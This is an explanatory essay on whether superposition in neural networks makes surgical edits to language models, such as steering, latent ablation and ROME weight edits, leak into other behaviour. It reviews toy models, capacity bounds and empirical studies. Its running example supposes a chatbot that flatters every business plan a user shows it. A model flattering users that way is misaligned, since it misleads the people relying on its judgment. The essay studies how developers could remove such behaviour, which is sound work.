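# Superposition and distributed representations as an objection to surgical model patching

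## What is the objection to patching a model surgically?

A surgical patch is an edit to a trained neural network that changes one behaviour wherever it occurs and changes nothing else. Developers usually correct a language model by training it further on examples of better answers, which changes many parameters at once and leaves developers with little idea of what else has changed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, hope instead to find the internal feature behind a bad behaviour and change only that feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists editing internal mechanisms and parameters among the field's goals. Skeptics object that a network does not represent its features separately, so an edit aimed at one feature will disturb others, miss part of its target, or both.

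### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation, written h below, is the vector that a layer produces at one position. Layers also contain neurons, units that each output a single number through a simple nonlinear function. The list of those numbers is also an activation.

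A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". It would be convenient if each feature had a neuron of its own, but Sharkey and colleagues review a long run of findings that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. In the picture that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work with, each feature has a direction w in the space of activations, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

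h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

People often confuse distributed representation with superposition. In a distributed representation, each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, meaning they are not perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a small example. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The two directions are still perpendicular, though, and rotating back restores the original code, so an editor who knew the directions could easily work with it. Overlapping directions are harder to edit because a readout for one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours,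 which researchers call interference. The features are still usable, since the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt also requires that a single decoder can recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model in advance. Researchers estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes one number for each dictionary entry,

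zᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative values into zero and training sets aᵢ and bᵢ. Its decoder adds up the dictionary directions dᵢ in those proportions, together with a constant vector c. Whatever the sum fails to rebuild is the error e:

h = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e

Training penalises both a large e and a large total of the zᵢ, so a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries, called latents, may use fewer than a hundred on a given token. A latent that is active only on French text looks like the model's French feature, but the training objective does not guarantee that latents match the model's features. The leftover e is called dark matter.

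### Three kinds of patch

Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan that a user shows it, and an SAE has turned up a latent that is active when the chatbot flatters. The developers could steer, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

A negative α pushes the model away from flattery. In this basic form, the push is the same at every position, whether or not the model was being flattering.

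They could instead ablate the latent by setting its value to zero:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Where the latent is inactive, zᵢ is zero and the activation passes through unchanged, which makes ablation look a good deal more local than steering. (Some experimenters substitute the latent's average value for zero. It also matters whether they subtract from the original activation, as in the formula, or pass on the SAE's rebuilt version, because the rebuilt version loses e as well.)

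A patch can also change the weights permanently. A layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W would use W + ΔW instead, which shifts its output by ΔWx. In the simplest case ΔW = uvᵀ, so the shift is (v · x)u, and any input with a nonzero component along v has some multiple of u added to its output. This change needs no extra steps at run time, but its effects on other inputs are hard to predict. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study a related difficulty in the connections between features, which they call weight superposition. They now consider it a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

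To count as surgical, any of these edits would have to meet three conditions. It must remove every case of the target behaviour, including flattery in Portuguese and flattery in a code review. It must leave everything else unchanged, including ordinary politeness and deserved praise. And the developers need a way to verify both for inputs they have not tried. An edit that changes something else has a side effect, and one that leaves part of the target behaviour in place is an incomplete removal. Either failure is a leak. Avoiding one can cause the other, because a larger α suppresses more of the flattery but also disturbs everything else more.

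Checking a surgical patch requires strong evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A claim reaches the fifth level when an experiment shows that steering changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth level requires an account of the features that predicts outcomes in cases it was not fitted to. Developers need something close to that if they want to vouch for a patch on inputs nobody has run.

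The requirement that a patch change nothing else must also allow for very small changes. A model's output probabilities are continuous, and almost any edit will shift some of them in the sixth decimal place. An argument that patches have side effects therefore has to concern effects large enough to matter, and geometry alone cannot determine how large that is.

### The argument in steps

The objection runs as follows.

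1. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so some feature directions overlap.
2. The units that researchers recover are not the network's own features. One latent may mix several features, and one feature may be split among several latents.
3. Part of the activation lies outside the recovered units altogether.
4. Therefore an edit to one recovered unit leaks.

Overlap between feature directions is mainly a reason to expect side effects. Adding αw₁ to an activation changes a readout along w₂ by α(w₁ · w₂), even though the second feature has not changed in the input. If the directions have length one and a cosine of 0.1 between them, adding 10w₁ changes the readout along w₂ by 1. Whether that matters depends on later layers, which may discard small values. Overlap is a weaker reason to expect incomplete removal, because subtracting f₁w₁ removes all of the first feature, however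 much its direction overlaps with others. But the editor must know f₁, and an estimate read off the activation contains interference, so the subtraction can be too large or too small.

The mismatch between latents and features can cause both kinds of leak. If a latent mixes flattery with politeness, ablating it damages politeness. If flattery is split among five latents, ablating one leaves the other four active. The main risk from dark matter is incomplete removal, because the ablation formula leaves any trace of flattery in e unchanged. Dark matter also makes removal harder to check, since a developer who inspects only the latents will not see any flattery left in e.

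This argument does not yet show that edits are *inherently* leaky, which is a stronger claim than that they leak with today's tools. Premises 2 and 3 are about the tools, and a better dictionary might weaken both. Premise 1 is about the network, but only networks trained in the usual way, and someone might train one with less overlap. To get from premise 1 to an inherent leak, a critic must also show that overlap always causes a disturbance big enough to matter. The argument also leaves out another cause of damage. A model may use the same feature for flattery and for consoling the bereaved, in which case removing it does harm even if all the model's directions are perpendicular to one another.

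Premise 2 assumes that the network has features for the dictionary to miss, but perhaps some of what a network computes does not consist of features at all. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of "feature" and say that they are not strongly attached to any. Shi and colleagues add a residual term to the sum of feature directions, for structure or noise that the features do not capture. Unlike the SAE's error e, this term belongs to the network, and a larger dictionary would not shrink it. If it is large and matters for behaviour, a critic could argue for inherent leakage without appealing to superposition.

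### The same quarrel around 1990

Philosophers and psychologists argued over much of this when neural networks were tiny. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the common-sense assumption that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Older computer models of memory gave each proposition its own node and links, so a programmer could delete one proposition without changing the rest.

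Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen propositions, among them "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They trained a second network in the same way on the same sixteen plus "Fish have eggs". Many weights differed between the two networks, and the differences did not correspond to the added proposition. They argue that each weight in such a network carries information about many propositions, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a part in an answer.

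The comparison is weaker evidence about patches than it looks. It shows that training does not put a new fact in one place, but it does not rule out adding the fact to the first network with a small, well-chosen change. Ramsey and colleagues raise a version of this reply. A computer may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. They concede that networks might contain a similar hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on whoever believes in it. (They claim only that if models of this kind are right about human memory, beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist.) Work on sparse autoencoders amounts to an attempt to meet that burden of proof, with feature directions as the candidate addresses.

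In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan gives a different answer, arguing that connectionism no more proves common-sense psychology false than quantum physics proves that there are no tables. This may defend the existence of beliefs, but it doesn't help someone editing a model, who needs a separable part to change.

Psychologists, meanwhile, were finding that training a network of this kind on something new can erase what it learned before. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the best-known experiment, which McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They taught a network the seventeen single-digit sums that include a one, and then the seventeen that include a two. Within five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. McCloskey and Cohen suspected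 that the cause was the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, claimed that forgetting is "a direct consequence of the overlap" between representations. To measure overlap, French took the smaller of each hidden unit's activations under two inputs and averaged over the units. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) overlap by 0.3. French then changed the training procedure so that each input came to rely on one or a few strongly active units. After learning eleven associations and then a twelfth, an ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average to relearn one of the originals. With one strongly active unit per input it needed 81, with two it needed 53, and with four it needed 326, almost no improvement.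 French expected networks with less overlap to generalise worse and thought this trade-off was inevitable. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, reviewed six remedies for forgetting and concluded that all of them worked by reducing or circumventing overlap in the hidden layer.

Researchers disagreed even then about whether the problem was inherent in distributed networks. French's 1999 review describes Kortge's argument that the learning rule was at fault. It also reports McRae and Hetherington's finding that, in highly structured domains, catastrophic interference disappeared if the network was first trained on a random sample from the domain. Today's language models are first trained on an enormous sample, so the danger to them may be smaller than the addition experiment suggests.

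The older experiments are also only a loose parallel to a surgical patch. McCloskey and Cohen trained on the new sums with nothing to protect the old ones, whereas a surgical patch is a carefully chosen change. French's overlap is activity shared across neurons, which changes when the axes are rotated, but the present objection depends on the angles between feature directions, which rotation leaves unchanged. The experiments make it plausible that changes spread through shared storage, but they don't show how far a well-aimed edit would spread.

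### Critics and proponents now

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the current case against the programme in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, that do not reduce to mechanisms a person could follow. They suggest that sparse autoencoders have been hard to get working reliably because some concepts may be "distributed too widely across the network", or because the model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human concepts.

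They do recommend one kind of editing, however, called representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them. They credit it with making models more honest and making them unlearn hazardous knowledge. Such an edit also pushes activations along a direction, so premise 1 applies to it as much as to an edit through an SAE latent. They also point out that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers. This makes it harder to remove a behaviour completely, since the behaviour may survive the loss of the part that seemed to produce it, but it is also a reason to doubt that every small disturbance does damage.

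On the proponents' side, Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger and sparser one, with the same features and no interference between them. If they are right, a surgical patch has a well-defined target in the larger network, and the open question is how much noise would disrupt the edit in the real one. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) goes further and hopes one day to support claims such as "a model will never lie" by solving both superposition and the problem of scale, which might yield a complete set of features to enumerate. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says the field's value for safety will increasingly "rise or fall" on the question of superposition.

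## How good is the evidence that models store features in superposition?

Researchers understand superposition best in networks small enough to inspect completely. The evidence from real language models is more limited and mostly indirect.

### The toy model

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew every feature in advance. Each input is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network stores them as a sum of feature directions, in a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. It must then rebuild the original values. To read out feature i, it takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's own direction, adds a constant, and turns negative results into zero:

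f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

What the network learns depends on how rare the features are. When it has two dimensions for five features that are active most of the time, it stores the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. As the features become rarer, it stores more of them, first in pairs that point in opposite directions and eventually all five in a regular pentagon. Dropping a feature causes an error every time the feature occurs, whereas sharing a dimension causes its worst errors when two overlapping features occur together, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

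Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores them in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) reads out the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. Both readouts are correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and h is zero, as it is when neither is active.

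The usual score for a readout is R², the share of a feature's variance that it accounts for. Here the ReLU readout scores

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear readout scores exactly 1/2 however rare the features are, because half the variance of h always comes from the other feature. A researcher who tested this layer with a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on activations) might conclude that it barely represents either feature. Sharing also beats the obvious alternative. A network that stored only the first feature and always answered zero for the second would have an expected squared error of p, against 2p² for the shared code, so sharing wins whenever p is below one half.

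Superposition in toy models also depends on how they are trained. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) kept the data the same and changed only the weight decay, a term in the training rule that shrinks weights. With strong decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. When they reversed the term, so that it pushed each feature's vector towards length one, the network represented nearly all the features, with overlapping directions.

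### How many features fit in a layer?

Suppose a layer of m dimensions stores d features, with d larger than m, and every feature direction has length one. (In this section d is a number of features, not the steering direction of the earlier formulas.) However the directions are arranged, their squared overlaps add up to at least a fixed amount:

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j

The proof starts with a d × d table of every dot product wᵢ · wⱼ. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions, so their squares add up to at least d²/m. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d for the off-diagonal entries, which is the bound. Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions meet it exactly, at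 7.5.

No training method can avoid this bound for directions of equal length, but the bound applies only to the total squared overlap, which is spread over many pairs. When there are many more directions (d) than dimensions (m), the average squared overlap can be as low as about 1/m. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that corresponds to a typical cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, roughly a sixth of the 0.1 in the earlier steering example.

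How many features can later layers then read back? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. One is that the activation is a sum of feature directions. The other is that a dot product with some fixed vector recovers each feature's value. Suppose at most k of the d features are active at once. If the reader may use any method, including a search for the sparsest set of features that explains the activation, classical results say that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough. For a linear readout, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log d is enough and that the layer needs at least

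(k²/log k) · log(d/k),

up to a constant that depends on the permitted error.

Since the number of features enters only through a logarithm, it can grow exponentially with width under either kind of readout. Simultaneous activity is much more expensive. Going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the required width by roughly ten for the sparse search and by roughly a hundred for the linear readout. Garg and colleagues show that giving the linear readout a constant and an activation function such as ReLU barely helps. That looks odd next to the two-feature example, where the ReLU made all the difference. But their guarantee has to hold for every combination of k active features, including the combination in which the two cancel, whereas R² averages over inputs and hardly notices a rare failure. (Shi and colleagues still list the exact width for readouts of this kind as an open question.)

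Garg and colleagues also show that, contrary to a common picture, overlapping feature directions do not always produce interference, because a readout for one feature need not point along that feature's own direction. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but two readouts recover both features perfectly because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. With more features than dimensions, though, a set of linear readouts cannot avoid interference altogether. Shi and colleagues show that for d independent features of equal variance in m dimensions, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least d − m times that variance. Reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least d(d − m)/m times the variance, so well-chosen readouts can reduce the minimum by a factor of d/m.

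### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, which takes far more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about a simple computation in which a network receives a list of yes-or-no features and reports, for chosen pairs, whether both are present. Storing the answers takes little room, because a layer can hold d′ of them in a number of dimensions proportional to log d′ if only a few are ever "yes" at once.

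The limit on computing features is tighter than the limit on storing them. Adler and Shavit consider a network that computes d′ features and can output them in any order, depending on its parameters. Specifying an order takes about d′ log d′ bits, so the parameters must hold at least that many. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with m × m parameters of fixed precision, then d′ cannot exceed the order of m²/log m. Doubling the width therefore squares the number of features that a layer can store but only about quadruples the number that it can compute.

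The limit applies to a network that must be able to handle the whole family of tasks, and a network built for only one task might be smaller. Even so, it suggests that the exponential storage figures are a poor guide to how many features a model can work with. The limit doesn't refute premise 1, since m²/log m is still far more than m.

Adler and Shavit built their efficient networks by hand, and it is less clear that ordinary training finds anything similar. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over one small case. In 2025 Braun and coauthors trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and coauthors then showed that the training target included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage vanished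 without it. In a follow-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the clean target. With squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. Language models train on neither of these losses, so they could resemble either network.

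### Evidence from language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for features in seven openly released Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time to detect features, including 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of its separate words. In the early layers, many neurons responded to a term but not to its words in other pairings. Over a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other token combination observed.

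This is what superposition would look like. Two-token phrases are also good candidates for superposition because only one can end at any given token, so their features never have to be active together. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that results like this could have another explanation. A model might have separate neurons for "is living", "is female" and "plays soccer". A probe for living female soccer players would then need all three neurons, even though no feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues think the "social security" result does not rule this out.

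In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found something closer to the opposite of superposition: neurons that each seemed to have a single meaning, such as French text or code in the Go language. They had expected this for broad properties of a text, which they thought were important enough for a dedicated neuron. They tested the French neuron by setting it to zero throughout. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with about 524,000 neurons, setting one such neuron to zero raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other contexts barely changed.

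The fall from 8% to 0.2% is hard to interpret. The effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold, so the larger model may spread the work over more neurons. It may also have backups, or it may have divided French into narrower features. None of these explanations requires overlapping directions. The experiment makes it unlikely that the larger model relies on one neuron for French, which matters to anyone hoping to edit neurons, but it is weak evidence for or against superposition. The smaller model's neuron is not a proven exception either, since Gurnee and colleagues warn that almost any sample would miss a sufficiently rare second meaning.

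Liu and colleagues studied how a model's performance depends on its size. In their toy model with strong superposition, the error fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, over a wide range of feature frequencies. They then examined the output layers of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. With more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, some directions must overlap. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

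The agreement is suggestive, but both parts of it have weaknesses. Random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlap measurement mainly shows that the token directions are spread out fairly evenly. The match in the loss is more interesting, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers in between must also contribute to the loss, and they have to assume that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. They also treat tokens as features. The directions in an output layer are for reading tokens out, and by Garg and colleagues' argument, these need not match the directions the model uses for storage. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis does not measure the intermediate layers, where an editor would look for something like flattery.

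One attempt to measure those layers uses sparse autoencoders. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity and turn the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active autoencoder latents give F = 4. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a score above 1 as superposition. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the score correlates with it at 0.94. In Pythia-70M, the score peaks in the early MLP layers and then declines. This fits with what Gurnee and colleagues also found: neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as one would expect if they were filtering out interference. Networks trained on small algorithmic tasks scored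 no higher than 1, perhaps because their features are not sparse. But the method counts latents, so an autoencoder that splits one feature into five will raise the score without any change in the model.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide more recent support in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sums of a few directions from a large fixed set, and texts combine the features in enough different ways, then no other set describes the activations as efficiently. Their theory predicts that larger autoencoders should keep many of the features that smaller ones find. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features found by the autoencoders with about 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. So much agreement would be surprising if the latents were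 arbitrary. But 70% of 4,000 is about 2,800, and embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions too, so the persistent features at that size need not outnumber the dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Much of the original motivation for superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than it has neurons, as the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees shows.

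Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and coauthors on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where each feature could have had its own neuron. The random starting weights sometimes put several features close to the same neuron, and training that favours sparse activity, or adds noise, can keep them there. Neurons may also mix features because a calculation requires it. Since xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], a network that multiplies two numbers may well have neurons that respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions and two features.

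Impressions of what a neuron means are not very reliable either. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and coauthors, in which people found a convincing pattern in the top examples for 82% of random directions and 80% of the model's real coordinates. Some networks may not need superposition. Yıldırım concluded this in 2026 about a transformer that forecasts time series, because widening an autoencoder's dictionary changed the forecasts very little. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from each of these causes.

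### The missing count

The direct way to settle the question would be to list features, choose a layer, and show that one readout recovers more of them, to a stated accuracy, than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues call the number of recoverable features per dimension the packing degree. In their September 2026 survey, they found no trained network for which anyone had reported it, so they leave open whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one. Gurnee and colleagues probed for only about a hundred properties, which is fewer than the number of neurons in a single layer of the smallest Pythia model.

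The main obstacle to counting a language model's features is that nobody has a reliable list of them, and using one from an autoencoder would mean assuming much of what the count is meant to test. A high count would not show that the model uses the features, because even suitable random networks make many simple combinations of their inputs readable. If the count were low, the researcher might have left features off the list or chosen a poor readout. Some features may also not be single directions, which would change what there is to count.

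Premise 1 was that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so some feature directions overlap. If features have directions, the overlap follows mathematically from there being more features than dimensions. That there are more features than dimensions is a well-supported hypothesis for early layers, but it is much less certain for middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found broad features that seemed to have their own neurons. It still seems likely, given how many things a language model can evidently tell apart and how little sparse features interfere with each other when they share dimensions.

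A critic of surgical patching needs to show that features overlap enough to matter. The critic doesn't strictly need to show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because two features can overlap even in a layer with room to spare, as "cat" and "happy" do. The mathematics guarantees a typical overlap of only about 1/√m, which shrinks as models get wider. Particular pairs of features may overlap much more than that, but finding out would require measuring the overlap in the trained model, since counting its features would not reveal it.

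## How does overlap between features turn an edit into a side effect?

When two feature directions overlap, pushing an activation along one also changes what later layers read along the other. In a wide layer the typical overlap can be very small, so the harm depends mostly on the few features that overlap most with the edited one, and on whether the edit applies to every input.

### Steering in a crowded layer

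Adding αdᵢ to an activation, where dᵢ is the direction found for feature i and has length one, shifts the reading of feature j along wⱼ by α(wⱼ · dᵢ). This leak is the same for every input. Real readings are seldom linear, however. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, handles nonlinear ones by replacing wⱼ with the gradient of the reading. The formula then holds only for small pushes, and the leak varies from input to input.

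In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features in random directions, two features typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. The squared overlaps between one direction and all the others add up to about 1,000,000/4,096, or 244. By the cross-talk bound, this sum must average at least 243 across features, so choosing the directions more carefully would hardly reduce it.

With α = 10, a typical reading shifts by 0.16. The squared shifts add up to about 24,400, against 100 for the intended change, but nearly all of that total comes from tiny shifts. Even the closest of a million random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with the edited direction, for a shift of 0.8. Suppose one feature is closely related to the edited one, as politeness might be to flattery, and has a cosine of 0.4. Its reading shifts by 4, about 25 times the typical amount, yet it adds only 16 to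 the total.

Later layers can discard the small shifts with a threshold. A neuron that computes ReLU(wⱼ · h − 3) outputs nothing until the reading passes 3. The model needs something like this even without steering, because its own features interfere with one another. If 50 features are active at strength 5, the reading of an unrelated inactive feature fluctuates by about √50 × 5/64 = 0.55. Steering raises that to 0.57, and a threshold of 3 removes nearly all of it. But the neighbour's shift of 4 exceeds the threshold, so the model behaves as if a little politeness were present when there was none.

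The negative bias that creates a threshold also shrinks the signal from features that are present, as Shi and colleagues point out. Nor does a threshold protect a feature that is already above it, because any shift passes in full into that feature's reading. This matters most for a developer who subtracts 10dᵢ to suppress flattery. An inactive politeness feature stays at zero, but one active at strength 5 drops to 1, which is below the threshold, so the model loses its politeness along with its flattery.

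The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why total overlap predicts damage poorly. Duan's measure of collateral change follows the same reasoning by counting the later latents that move by more than a set amount. Whether crowded directions predict that count in real models is a separate empirical question.

### Edits that act only when the feature is active

Proponents can reply that steering is needlessly blunt, since ablation changes nothing where the latent is inactive. Suppose flattery and politeness are each active on one token in a thousand, independently of each other. Constant steering against flattery disturbs politeness every time it occurs, while ablating flattery disturbs politeness only when both are active, on one token in a million.

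Another advantage of ablation is that it can remove interference, whereas steering adds it. If the developer has the right direction and the right strength, the edit subtracts exactly fᵢwᵢ. The reading of politeness then loses fᵢ(wⱼ · wᵢ), which was interference from flattery, and becomes what it would have been if the activation had never contained flattery. In this idealised case, overlap alone gives a critic no reason to expect a side effect.

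Real ablations fall short of this because the developer has to estimate the feature's strength, and the estimate also contains interference. With a cosine of 0.4 between the two features, politeness at strength 10 produces a flattery reading of 4 even when no flattery is present. A detector with a threshold of 3 would fire, and the edit would subtract this false reading from the activation.

The reply is weakest where it assumes that features occur independently. Related features are the most likely to overlap strongly, and they also tend to occur together. If half of all flattering tokens are also polite, ablating flattery affects politeness half the time it acts. The model may even depend on the overlap. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Prieto and coauthors in which correlated features help to reconstruct each other, so removing one would make the reading of the other too low.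 But training may instead leave features that often occur together well separated, so an editor would have to measure the overlap between the pair in question.

Experiments on image generators provide some evidence that it helps to separate finding a concept from changing it. Shi and colleagues report experiments by Cassano and coauthors on methods that erase a concept by multiplying autoencoder latents by a negative number. With one method, 57% of the images had visible artifacts, compared with 1% or 2% for unmodified generators. When the experimenters instead used the latents only to find the affected patches of the image, and then replaced those patches, 16.3% had artifacts. They changed both the content of the edit and its location, so the comparison is not a clean test of conditional editing. The negative multipliers had also pushed many activations outside their normal range.

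### The same leak in weights

Permanent edits cause side effects through similar arithmetic. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats part of a model as a memory that maps keys to values. Each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, and the matrix W turns those neurons' activations into the block's output. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle". The value is the output Wk, which helps the model continue with "Seattle".

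They chose this place after an experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They corrupted the subject of a sentence with noise, then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, raised it by up to 1.6 points at the same token.

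Their editing method is called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that the key k* produces v*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible in total squared error. The solution is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the change by the key kⱼ of some other subject gives the leak:

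(W′ − W)kⱼ = p · (v* − Wk*), with p = k*ᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The number p is 1 for the edited key. If p is 0.05 for another landmark, that landmark's output receives 5% of the change intended for the Space Needle. The factor C⁻¹ discounts directions in which keys are generally large, so p measures overlap after "whitening", a rescaling that makes the keys vary equally in every direction.

No choice of weights can bring the total leak to zero when there are many more keys than neurons. The squares of p over all the keys in C add up to 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). For n keys in a layer of m neurons, the values of kᵀC⁻¹k add up to m, so they average m/n and their reciprocals average at least n/m. With 100,000 keys and 16,000 neurons, the sum of squares therefore averages at least about 6 across the possible choices of edited key, and the edited key itself contributes 1. This total corresponds to the 244 in the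 steering example, and again the harm depends on how it is distributed.

A single edit seems to do little visible damage, but problems appear when edits accumulate. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of edits in a test with 10,000 records. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues found that its edits carried over to other phrasings and stayed specific to the subject.

### How much do stored facts overlap?

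Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extend the derivation to a series of edits. If edit i changes its own output by δᵢ, then after n edits the output for an untouched key kⱼ has moved by

p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ

They conclude that lossless editing requires every p to be zero. They then measured p between 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. In every layer, p was near zero for most pairs and much larger for a few. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models.

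They tracked the trend with kurtosis, which compares the extremes of a distribution with its typical spread. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, which they interpret as weaker superposition. But doubling every overlap would leave the kurtosis unchanged. A higher value can equally mean that the rare large overlaps, which someone editing the model has to worry about, stand out more from the rest.

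The largest overlaps may also have a simpler cause than Hu and colleagues suggest. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, p was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. After a handful of such pairs, the next highest value was 0.13. Hu and colleagues think the model treats these facts as closely related, and expect that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would change Bukovsky's too. But in every pair at 1.00, the two subjects end in the same characters, and the key comes from the subject's last token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token as input. If two subjects have the same last token, their keys in that layer must be identical, and an edit there would affect both because of the shared token rather than superposition.

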